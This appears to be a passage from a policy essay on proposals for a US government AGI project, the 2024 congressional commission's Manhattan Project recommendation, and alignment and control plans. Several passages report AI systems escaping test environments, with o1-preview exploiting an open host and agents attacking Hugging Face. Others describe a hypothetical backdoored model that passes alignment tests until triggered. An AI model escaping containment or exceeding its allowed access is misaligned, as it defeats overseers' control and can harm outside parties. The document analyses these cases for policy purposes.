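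He thinks security alone might be enough to justify this. He doubts that any private company can keep its models from a foreign intelligence service that has made stealing them its top priority. Researchers would have to accept strict vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave, and the government would have to guard the data centers against sabotage or attack. People worried only about alignment also have reason to want much of this, as was true of his memo at OpenAI.

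Without the merger, competition among American companies could also keep them from using a lead over China. Suppose the best American company is a year ahead of China but only two months ahead of the next American company. It can't spend six months on alignment without falling behind at home. Aschenbrenner notes that Western companies would have to coordinate to use any of the lead, and he doesn't trust them to do it under commercial pressure. Regulation that bound all of them equally could in principle have the same effect as the merger, but he thinks it would be too slow for an intelligence explosion, in which officials might have only days to decide on a delay.

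He also argues that a company that controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, so he wants the system under the same chain of command as the armed forces. He would have the Senate confirm The Project's senior officials. He trusts the constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders more than the special governance structures of AI companies, which "collapsed the first time they were tested". This presumably refers to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 before he returned within days.

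This is a reasonable argument against leaving the decision to a chief executive, but a weaker argument that the government would be safe. Aschenbrenner worries that a dictator would replace people who might refuse orders with obedient machines, but an American president could replace the human generals who refuse illegal orders in the same way. Alignment wouldn't prevent this unless developers built the system to refuse unlawful orders, including the president's. James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, goes further. He argues that if AGI really gave its owner almost unlimited power, racing for it would make little sense, because nobody could design safeguards strong enough to trust even their own government with it.

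Aschenbrenner models his proposed alliance on the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and agreed not to use it without each other's consent. He would include Britain because Google DeepMind is there, Japan and South Korea for their part in making chips, and the NATO countries for their industry. He hopes the allies would also act as a check on America's use of its power.

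The coalition would offer other countries, including dictatorships, a deal modeled on nuclear nonproliferation. It would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. China would get its offer once the United States was clearly going to win, at which point Aschenbrenner thinks China would have no choice but to negotiate.

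He calls this "the only path that's been shown to work", but the nuclear precedent isn't a very good fit. The American monopoly ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, Britain, France and China had also tested bombs, and the United States and the Soviet Union had negotiated the text together. Neither had a decisive advantage over the other. The treaty is better evidence that rivals who can destroy each other sometimes find it useful to keep other countries from acquiring the same weapons.

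The timing of the offer is also awkward. Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first while rivals still have a chance of stopping the leader. China may still hope to win if America makes the offer too early, and may already have attacked the data centers if America waits too long. China would also have to trust America's promise not to interfere, even though it could no longer punish America for breaking it. Aschenbrenner thinks China would accept because the alternative would be worse. Perhaps it would, but China has nuclear weapons and could respond to an ultimatum in other ways.

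The Project hasn't started. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the ability to develop new models and the knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses still lie mainly with private companies. Aschenbrenner's prediction could still come true, since he allowed until 2028.

### Whether the advantage would be decisive

Aschenbrenner gives an unusually concrete argument that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the rest, though he did not invent the idea. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces its popularity among US policymakers to the period after ChatGPT's release, when the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage" circulated together with the beliefs that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly.

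The main comparison in *Situational Awareness* is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. *Situational Awareness* puts the coalition's losses at 292 people and 31 tanks, and Iraq's at 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. It attributes the difference to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, including in guided weapons, sensors and early stealth aircraft. Superintelligence might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in AI could be worth as much as the coalition's lead over Iraq.

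Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner argues that the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He says better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would enter enemy territory and sabotage its nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. As a small preview of better defenses, he cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99% of roughly 300 drones and missiles. That defense was very successful against conventional warheads, but if all 300 had carried nuclear warheads, the same interception rate would have allowed about three nuclear explosions.

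Fearon cites Aschenbrenner and rejects this premise. He points out that North Korea's economy is tiny beside those of the United States, China or South Korea, yet none of them can safely invade it. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so the enemy's wealth and better tanks no longer protect it. AGI could change that only if it made possible either a first strike that destroyed all of the other side's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense.

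He doubts both, mainly because so much would have to go right at once. The attacker must find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store of warheads, with equipment it has never been able to test on the real task. If such a strike has 1,000 necessary steps, each with an independent 99.9% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is about 37%. That number is only an illustration, and backup systems would improve it, but the attacker wouldn't know the true figure.

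The defender can make its nuclear deterrent harder to defeat at fairly low cost by adding decoys, choosing launch sites at random, and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Fearon suggests that a country facing excellent missile defenses could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's cities in advance. A colleague of his proposes moving missile submarines into large lakes, such as Baikal in Russia or Qinghai in China, beyond the reach of antisubmarine forces. Some of these measures are frightening in themselves, and they mean that a country trying to escape nuclear deterrence might end up less safe than before.

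Fearon concedes that an AGI lead could matter in war. It might help one side seize territory that the other didn't consider vital, and if only one side could disable the other's communications, that ability could be very powerful for a while. He grants that he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds, and says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security as independent agents. He therefore disputes the claim that winning the race brings dominance, but doesn't assess the danger of losing control of AI.

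Aschenbrenner could reply that Fearon underestimates what a billion superintelligent scientists might invent. Fearon answers such arguments by saying that we can't discuss policy sensibly if we may imagine any ability the laws of physics allow. That is fair, though it doesn't show that such inventions are impossible. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, disagrees with Fearon and argues that a large enough lead in AI could make a disarming first strike possible again.

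Much depends on how long the lead lasts. Aschenbrenner's billions of drones and thousands of interceptors per missile would require factories, which a rival would probably notice in time to respond. He also describes a faster route, in which a lead of months is enough because superhuman hackers shut down the enemy's forces and small drone swarms threaten its leaders with instant death. This works only if the hackers can break into nuclear systems that their owners have strong reasons to isolate, and if no submarine crew has orders to retaliate when its government disappears. Fearon seems to me to have the better argument about a lead of months. Nobody has much evidence about a lead of many years backed by an industrial explosion.

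Other researchers doubt that the first country to have AGI would turn it into power fastest. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) accepts that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to strike back. But he adds that, in the history of military innovation, the ability to adopt a technology has usually mattered more than inventing it first. The Gulf War fits this rather well. The coalition won because it had already bought the weapons in large numbers and trained soldiers to use them, not because its laboratories had made a discovery the year before.

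*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is mainly about how technology is converted into power. It describes how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose influence as AGI develops, and concludes that having AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) expects AGI to bring real military advantages, but smaller ones for the first country to have it than most people assume.

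If these critics are right, several of Aschenbrenner's other premises also weaken. Coming second would be bad for the United States but would not end its independence. A country that cheated on a treaty would gain less, and a government with a lead could use more of it to work on alignment without fearing for its survival. Alignment would still be needed, because a system can do enormous harm even if it cannot defeat a nuclear power.

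Leaders may act on the premise even if it is false. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, warns that a government might attack a rival's AI program because it feared a disarming strike that was technically impossible. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) provides a little evidence of how much this belief matters, from a series of exercises in which participants advised the US government after the development of an AGI. Those who thought the AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. A government that believed in such an advantage seems unlikely to stop for six months of alignment research.

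### The 2027 forecast

The argument is also urgent because Aschenbrenner expects AGI around 2027, an intelligence explosion by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2030. Two months after the essays appeared, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security*, published by Lawfare, that the 2027 date rested on "leaps of faith". He argued that language models matched patterns without really reasoning, that good training data might run out, and that nobody knew how to stop models from making things up. He did not think more computing power alone would fix these problems within three years.

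He also explained that the date mattered for policy because leaders who believe a contest for survival will be over in three years can justify almost anything, from nationalizing companies to excluding foreign researchers. With ten more years, researchers could make progress on alignment and governments could build some trust.

Some of his technical evidence is out of date, and reasoning no longer looks like the barrier he thought it was. He cited the ARC test, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which the best model scored 43% in July 2024 and people averaged 84%. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports a verified score of 97.5% for that model on the first version of the test.

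His doubts about reliability have held up better. OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

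OpenAI's target for a fully automated AI researcher is March 2028, a few months later than Aschenbrenner's forecast, though a company's target for its own product is not an impartial prediction. Forecasters outside the companies mostly expect a longer wait. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus gave October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050, using a much more demanding definition of AGI and assuming that it arrives this century.

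So 2027 now looks somewhat early, but much less far-fetched than it did to Kannegieter. He argued for the value of an extra decade, but the United States may get only a few extra years. Even those would help alignment researchers a good deal, and the country wouldn't have to give up any of its lead over China to get them.

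## The congressional commission's Manhattan Project recommendation

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner predicted a government AGI program, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to create one. Congress had set up the commission in October 2000 to report on how trade and economic relations with China affect American national security. Congressional leaders of both parties choose its 12 members, who hold hearings and publish an annual report. The commission can't fund programs or make rules, and Congress is free to ignore its advice.

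The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission submitted its *2024 Report to Congress* on 19 November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The commission made 32 recommendations and picked out ten as the most important, with the AGI proposal first. All 12 members voted for the report as a whole, so the vote doesn't show whether each of them supported the AGI proposal.

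### A race without a safety condition

The Commission wants Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which is roughly the usual meaning. But it adds that these systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which describes superintelligence. The Commission treats the two as a single goal, although controlling superintelligence would require superalignment, which nobody has achieved.

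It asks for two actions in particular. One is to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority," with funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Federal agencies depend largely on money that Congress grants a year at a time, so they find it hard to commit to purchases four years ahead. A data center takes a long time to build and longer to pay for itself. With multiyear authority, an agency could sign a contract for five years of computing from a data center that doesn't exist yet, and the company could borrow against the contract to build it.

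The other action is a "DX rating" for items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem". Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the government can attach a rating to an order, and the supplier must fill it ahead of ordinary commercial orders. Most rated military orders carry a "DO" rating. DX orders take priority over DO orders, and the Pentagon reserves the DX rating for its most urgent programs, such as its new ballistic missile submarines.

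Suppose Nvidia is about to ship 50,000 chips to a cloud company when the AGI program places a DX order for 40,000. If Nvidia can't meet both orders on time, the program gets its 40,000 and the cloud company waits for most of its chips. The government still has to pay, and the rating doesn't let it confiscate anything. The Commission doesn't define the AI ecosystem, which might include electrical transformers and memory chips as well as AI processors. Power utilities, which also need transformers, would then move back in the queue, along with any military program that had only a DO rating.

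Neither action depends on whether the resulting system is safe. The Commission sets no test that a model must pass before the program builds a larger one. It reserves no computing power for alignment research and doesn't say when the program should stop. Its only standard is that the work should proceed "at a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership".

The Commission presents the two actions as examples, and Congress could add safety conditions to the law. Both powers could also help with alignment, though the Commission doesn't suggest using them that way. An agency that pays for the computers can write requirements into the contract, and a priority rating could help safety researchers get chips sooner.

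### Safety and control in the Commission's chapter

The recommendation opens the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, which has about 25 pages on AI. The word "alignment" doesn't appear in those pages. The Commission uses it shortly before them in a different sense, to describe how the Chinese Communist Party tries to keep the country's scientists in "alignment with Party priorities".

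The word "control" appears often, mostly in discussions of export controls, the Party's control of industry, and military command and control. The members do consider whether people should let machines make military decisions. They report that Chinese leaders may be reluctant to defer to an AI's recommendations, and that an AI trained with little data from real wars might give commanders false assessments. Experts in both countries also fear that AI could speed up a crisis by encouraging hasty decisions. These concerns would also apply to an American AGI, but the Commission raises them mainly to explain what might hold back the Chinese army.

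The chapter's passages on safety are mostly about diplomacy. The Commission calls China's engagement "surface-level", listing its attendance at the Bletchley summit, its support for a UN resolution and a meeting with American officials in Geneva. It complains that Beijing had not publicly answered an American request to promise that only humans would control nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed on that principle in Lima on 16 November, after the Commission had finished its research and three days before it released the report.

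The Commission comes closest to discussing alignment in a passage on Chinese censorship. Chinese regulators require companies to test their chatbots with between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to see whether the answers are "safe". Companies must also submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model will refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. This is a kind of alignment, though it serves the Chinese state and the systems are only chatbots. The Commission expects these requirements to slow China down, but it doesn't consider that the United States might have to accept some delay to make a much more powerful system controllable.

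### The Commission and Aschenbrenner

People often cite the Commission and *Situational Awareness* together because both call for the United States to reach AGI before China and both invoke the atomic bomb, but their arguments are quite different. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly to buy time for alignment, and a merged, secure project to protect that lead.

The Commission wants money and priority for companies that could go on competing with one another. It doesn't say who would run the program, how the program would protect its models from theft, or what the United States would do with AGI. In the chapter, the members worry that China gets access to American technology through open models and rented cloud computing, but they attach no security requirement to the AGI program. Somebody who believed everything in *Situational Awareness* would have good reason to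 oppose this proposal, because if China can steal the models, speeding up the American program also speeds up China's.

The Commission does not claim that alignment is necessary for winning the race, or that winning is necessary for alignment. It may take control of the system for granted. It speaks of "acquiring" a "capability", and a government has a capability only if the system does what the government wants. Assuming control is reasonable for most weapons, but for a system that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task, it means assuming that somebody has solved superalignment.

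### How the idea reached Washington

Several events in 2024 could suggest a link between Aschenbrenner and the Commission, but they do not establish one. In July, six weeks after he published *Situational Awareness*, the Washington Post reported that allies of Trump had drafted an executive order to start a series of "Manhattan Projects" for military AI and review regulations they considered burdensome. In September, Ivanka Trump recommended the essays to her followers on X and repeated their forecast of AGI by 2027. In November, Jacob Helberg, a Commission member and adviser to the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

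There is little evidence that Aschenbrenner's essays influenced the recommendation. The draft order called for several military technology projects rather than one AGI project, and the reporting didn't trace that idea to the essays. Ivanka Trump's post shows that someone close to the next president had read Aschenbrenner and liked him, but she held no office. The Commission held its hearing on emerging technologies in February 2024, four months before the essays appeared, and its discussion of AI doesn't mention him. He may well have helped make the idea respectable in Washington, but nobody has documented that he put it into the report.

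Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, suspected that some of the members had inserted the recommendation late, as a trial balloon. He couldn't find the terms "AGI" or "Manhattan Project" anywhere else in the nearly 800-page report, and he thought the prose didn't match the rest. In the version he quoted that week, AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds. The Commission's text now reads "surpass", so someone apparently corrected it after publication. Ball's conclusion is tentative, as he said, but it would explain why the members gave so little support to the proposal they ranked first.

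### Thin evidence and unasked questions

Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes about the race to build superintelligence, objected that the Commission gave no evidence that China was racing to AGI. China does want to lead the world in AI, and the government's 2017 plan aimed to do so by 2030. But the plan's target for that year was an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $140 billion at the Commission's exchange rate, which is smaller than one would expect from a government about to build a machine that transforms the whole economy. Lovely compared the Commission's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, though it turned out to have four.

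The Commission's chapter largely supports his view. The Commission reports that the United States led in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power. American and Chinese engineers told the New York Times in February 2024 that Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI, and Alibaba's chairman said two months later that the gap was at least two years. By June, some analysts thought the best Chinese models matched GPT-4 on certain measures, but OpenAI had released that model 15 months earlier. The official policies the Commission describes are mostly about using AI in Chinese industry.

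The Chinese military's publicly known purchases don't look like preparation for AGI either. The Commission cites a study of 119 AI contracts that the Chinese army awarded between April and November 2020. Autonomous vehicles accounted for 38%, intelligence and surveillance for 17%, and command and control for only 4%. These figures predate ChatGPT, as the Commission points out, so they are weak evidence of what the army wanted in 2024.

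Lovely also found mistakes that suggest nobody with much technical knowledge had read the draft. The Commission refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". These errors are embarrassing but, as a reader of Lovely's article pointed out, they have little bearing on whether China wants AGI. The reader added that a public plan from 2017 is weak evidence about what Chinese leaders privately wanted seven years later.

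Lovely answered that if a congressional commission looked for evidence that China was racing to build AGI and couldn't produce any, that was informative in itself. I think he is mostly right, though the Commission's members received classified briefings and can put sensitive findings in a classified annex, so they may have known more than they published. But Helberg made his claim publicly without giving public evidence, and he did not reply when Lovely asked him for comment.

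Ball was more interested in the questions the Commission had failed to ask, starting with why AGI would resemble an atomic bomb more than electricity or the computer. No modern army can fight without computers, which help to design weapons, move supplies and pass on orders, but they are not its most fearsome weapons. To get the military benefits of such a technology, a government would need to spread it through thousands of offices and factories, and a crash program to invent it would be only a small part of the work. Many of the military uses the Commission describes, such as drones that recognize targets, don't require AGI.

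He also doubted that the United States would necessarily win a race between government programs. He cited Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, who thought China could build an enormous data center near the Three Gorges Dam in six months and pool its best chips there. The Commission partly supports this view, describing a Chinese project to move data centers to western provinces with cheap land and power. The project had attracted more than $34 billion by June 2024, about $6 billion of it from the government. The Commission also reports that state direction has wasted a lot of money in China, and that most of the government's technology investment funds have fallen short of their goals. American officials might do better, but the Commission doesn't explain why they would.

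Ball also asked how the program would work, including whether the government would merge the AI companies and, if so, whose technical approach it would choose. Many of the companies' researchers are foreigners, and it wasn't clear that they could work on a secret American project. The program would also have to rely on some companies that the government was suing or investigating for having too much market power.

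He was less accurate about the technology. He doubted that AGI would need data centers costing $100 billion, partly because of reports that month that the newest models had fallen short of their developers' hopes. AI companies have since kept building larger data centers, and more capable models have followed. But private investors have paid for most of this, which makes it harder to say what a government program would have added. It might have added alignment research, since investors have less reason to pay for work that delays a product, though the Commission did not make that argument.

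### How well the bomb fits

The comparison with the bomb has been more popular than the proposal itself. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She thinks nuclear analogies have prevailed over dozens of others and are misdirecting AI policy in important respects.

The original Manhattan Project began with better evidence than the Commission offers. Cirincione's *History of the Nuclear World, Part I* describes how Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in August 1939 that Germany might be working on a uranium bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee, which had allocated just $6,000 by the following spring. He moved faster in 1941, after British studies arrived and his informal science adviser, Vannevar Bush, pressed him. The most important of these studies was a memorandum by Otto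 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who estimated that five kilograms of uranium could explode with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite.

Roosevelt therefore had a rough calculation of what the weapon would do before he committed much money to it. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for AGI. The bomb's builders could also find out whether they had succeeded by testing it in the desert. Experts still disagree about which AI systems would count as AGI, and the Commission's definition covers two very different levels of ability. The people running an AGI program might therefore have trouble telling when they had won and could safely slow down.

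The physicists faced one question that resembles the problem of losing control. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion could start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that such a reaction would die out because it would lose energy faster than it produced it. They could settle the question by calculation because they understood the relevant laws well. Alignment researchers have no theory that would let them rule out a catastrophe this way before they switch on a superintelligence. A program that faithfully copied the Manhattan Project would therefore try to do the calculation first, and would have to consider what to do if nobody could.

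Once the bomb worked, its owners had to keep other people from stealing it or setting it off without permission. American officials call this "surety", meaning that the weapons are safe, secure and under positive control. Gibbons argues that surety is much harder for AI. Armies lock up warheads, but companies make money by distributing their models as widely as possible. Unlike warheads, AI agents can also act on their own. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face to get information for their task. Gibbons concludes that if AI poses the existential threat some experts describe, it needs at least the same standard of surety as nuclear weapons, though she is unsure whether anyone can achieve it.

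She also compares who makes decisions about nuclear weapons and AI. The president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons, but voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order. The heads of AI companies decide whether to release powerful models without any such mandate. This is a reasonable argument for more government oversight, but the Commission's plan would give the same executives more money and chips without adding any oversight.

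But government control doesn't guarantee more caution. Gibbons recounts how Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it would not give up its limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, which the courts found unlawful. Under the Commission's contracting authority, an agency could pay companies to do alignment research, or it could insist that they remove restrictions it found inconvenient, so the contract may well determine whose intentions an aligned system serves.

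Governments built the bomb themselves, whereas private companies are building advanced AI. A Foreign Affairs analysis, which the Romanian news outlet Digi24 summarizes in *Norocul se poate epuiza*, stresses this difference and adds that uranium is much easier to track than copies of a model. It also points out that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, whose destruction convinced the public that nuclear weapons were dangerous. AI systems that escape their test environments have so far done limited damage that most people never notice.

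### The race with Germany

Germany, the feared rival in the original race, made little effort to build a bomb. In 1942, German officials considered a crash program and decided against it, partly because they didn't expect a bomb in time to affect the war. The Americans and British became confident that Germany had no such program only from late 1944 onwards, when their teams reached captured German scientists and papers. By then the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people.

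Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left the project in December 1944 because its purpose was gone. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bomb on Japan eight months later, after Germany had surrendered. According to Cirincione, Einstein later called his letter to Roosevelt the one mistake of his life and said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb. An opinion article on Common Dreams concludes from this history that the United States should not start a second Manhattan Project for AI.

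I don't think the history is quite that decisive. In 1939 Germany had excellent physicists, had taken over uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and had stopped selling the ore. It was reasonable to fear a German bomb, and wrongly dismissing the threat would have been a disaster. China's AI industry today is also far larger than Germany's nuclear program ever was. Chinese companies publish many of their models, so we don't need spies to know that they build capable ones.

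The better lesson from the Manhattan Project is about misjudging a rival's intentions. American leaders were wrong for years about what Germany was trying to do, and when they found out, the program had enough momentum to continue without its original reason. If the United States is similarly wrong about China, and Beijing is not racing to superintelligence, then it has more time for alignment research than it thinks. A crash program would waste that time, a loss the Manhattan Project didn't have to worry about. The Commission would need good intelligence about Chinese plans to weigh that loss, and it could ask Congress to fund the intelligence first. It could also recommend that officials review the program's purpose whenever that intelligence changed.

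The Americans were in a real race with the Soviet Union, but they didn't know how much of their own work the Soviets were using. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets details of the bomb's design despite the strictest wartime secrecy. The Commission recommends a program like the Manhattan Project, but without the secrecy.

Others accept the comparison but disagree about what made the Manhattan Project succeed. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the real lessons were talent and steady research funding, and that China is applying them while America risks forgetting them. The Commission's figures lend this some support. In 2019, 65% of the world's most elite AI researchers worked in the United States and less than 3% in China; by 2022 the shares were 57% and 12%. Many of the physicists who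 built the bomb were refugees from Europe, and a country that wanted to repeat their success might start with its visa rules. It would need some of the researchers it attracted to work on alignment, which has always been a small field.

### What the government has done since

Congress has not created the program. The Trump administration has adopted much of the language of a race and some of the language of the Manhattan Project, but it has not started a government effort to build AGI. The Commission's next annual report is due by December 2026.

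In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*, which Ball, who had by then joined the administration, helped draft. The plan relies on private companies to develop the models and promises them fewer regulations and faster permits for data centers. But it also recommends government research on the interpretability, control and robustness of AI systems, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The plan's reason is that armed forces can't safely depend on systems whose behavior nobody can predict.

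This is a modest version of the claim that alignment is necessary for victory, and the Commission could easily have included it. The plan was written with military reliability in mind more than the danger of a superintelligence escaping control. But the two problems overlap, and an official who had never worried about loss of control could support research on both. The plan does not require companies to do this research before training more capable models.

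In November 2025, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Under the order, the Department of Energy combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data to train AI models for science and build AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The aim is faster progress in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and new materials. The order doesn't direct the department to build AGI, and it doesn't make alignment research a condition of the work.

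Still, the mission is probably the nearest existing thing to the Commission's program. It gives the government some of the computers and staff that a larger effort would need, and a system that automates research might contribute to an intelligence explosion even if nobody intended it to. A future administration could expand the mission in that direction, and the expanded program would need safety conditions that neither Trump's order nor the Commission's recommendation contains.

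On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it doesn't commit the government to build anything. Auditors could ask what a company has done about alignment, and a careful board might insist on an answer, but the reported terms don't require any particular research or say when a company must stop.

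Trump then named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026). The appointment gives one official a reason to ask who is responsible for controlling AGI systems, which the Commission's members had not asked when they proposed to race for them. It does not by itself start an AGI program or require anyone to work on alignment.

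## Plans for a government project with alignment built in

Two plans from 2025 deal with much of what the Commission left out, including who could stop a dangerous training run. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) describe what it would take to build superintelligence without losing it to China or losing control of it. Jeremie and Edouard Harris's firm, Gladstone AI, advises the US government on AI and security. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes that the government has already taken over AGI development and asks how to make that less dangerous. Both plans give alignment its own staff and some power to delay the project.

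### Gladstone AI's investigation

The Harris brothers spent a year on their report and interviewed more than 100 people, including special forces operators, intelligence officers, AI researchers, data center builders and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they toured a data center with former special forces operators, who looked for ways to attack it. Nearly all the people they quote are anonymous, and the brothers blacked out many passages before publication, so outsiders can't check some of their most alarming claims.

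One of those claims, that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, comes from a former defense official with long experience in counterintelligence. A former OpenAI researcher also described two security flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable model, and said they went unfixed for months. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated, according to Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

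The brothers conclude that the United States has no lead over China until it secures its AI companies. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to use a lead to work on alignment, because even a year's lead disappears once China copies the model. An expert told the brothers that reaching even the second-highest level on a common scale of AI security would take 18 months to two years. The highest level would almost certainly require new data centers.

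Supply chains are a weakness too, since Chinese factories make many of the transformers, generators and other parts that American data centers need. The brothers also worry about a chip called a baseboard management controller, which monitors a server's temperature and power and keeps running when the server is off. One company in Taiwan makes 70% of these chips, and whoever controls one has deep access to its server. The operators described a physical attack that would cost $20,000 to $30,000 and could put a $2 billion data center out of action for six months or more, although some simple additions to the building would block the cheapest versions.

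A former Israeli intelligence operative told the brothers that the worst outcome would be an American superintelligence with a Chinese backdoor in its weights. It might pass every alignment test and obey the US government until somebody in Beijing sent the right signal. The brothers argue that a project can't treat control and security as separate problems. They are right about this case, because an alignment team that trusts its data and hardware is assuming that the security team has done its job.

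### Control as a project requirement

Harris and Harris asked 12 current and former AI company researchers how likely people were to lose control of a superintelligence. Typical answers ranged from 10% to 80%. The brothers saw no clear difference between researchers with a financial interest in the companies and those without one, which is some evidence that such warnings aren't a sales pitch. But the sample was small and came from the brothers' own contacts, so it is weak evidence of what the field thinks, and the wide range mostly reflects disagreement among the researchers.

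The brothers also describe a hacking test of o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model had to recover a piece of text from a program, but a bug kept the program from starting. It scanned the network, found that the testers had accidentally left the host machine open to commands, and used that access to start a new copy of the program that printed the text. Nobody had told it to break out of its test environment. It did so only to finish the job, which makes the example more worrying for a project that plans to give such systems military tasks.

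Those tasks are the brothers' main reason for caring about control. They want the project to develop AI tools that would stop adversaries from threatening the United States, and they point out that such a tool is useless if it behaves unpredictably, so victory depends on alignment. They also want victory, or at least a lead, for the sake of alignment, because they argue that a longer lead gives people more time to learn how to control superintelligence.

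They propose a full-time official for AI control, with technical expertise and direct access to the project's leaders. They would also set aside a significant share of computing power and staff for control methods that might work on superintelligence. They think the government should pay for this because investors won't. The brothers expect the project to cost well over $300 billion a year, roughly what the largest cloud companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025. They want private investors to fund most of the capabilities work in return for a share of the profits. The Department of Energy would probably supervise the project, while the AI companies would do the daily work.

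The brothers think the project must attack Chinese AI efforts from its first day because defenses alone could not protect it. They suggest that the project might sometimes loosen the containment of its own AI so that the AI could help with cyberattacks. The control official would then have the difficult job of judging whether it was safe to release a system into foreign networks when the project might not regain control of it.

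According to Perrigo, the brothers neither support nor oppose building the project. That is formally correct, and they recommend better security whether or not the government starts one. Still, they warn that time to start is running out, and they consider a Chinese superintelligence far worse than the risks of an American effort. However, they also want better intelligence on China, partly so that the United States could choose not to build superintelligence if it seemed uncontrollable, and they blacked out the lines that follow this point.

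### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should run an AGI project. She announces four priorities for such a project but sets out only three: continually assessing how hard alignment is, keeping the option of abandoning the rush to AGI, and planning from the start for the world after AGI. Under the first priority, staff would track, for example, whether methods for reducing deception still work as models grow. If they don't, the project should be willing to stop, even though its purpose is to beat America's adversaries to AGI.

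Her seven safety features are meant to make such a decision possible.

| Feature | What it involves | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Reports at regular intervals, after set increases in computing power, and when a listed capability appears; protection for dissenters | Leaders hear of a danger too late, or staff are afraid to report it |
| Pause protocols | Risk limits, emergency halts and checkpoints | A dangerous run continues because nobody has the authority to stop it |
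| Board oversight | Civilian technical experts with legal power over training and internal use | Project leaders approve their own risky decisions |
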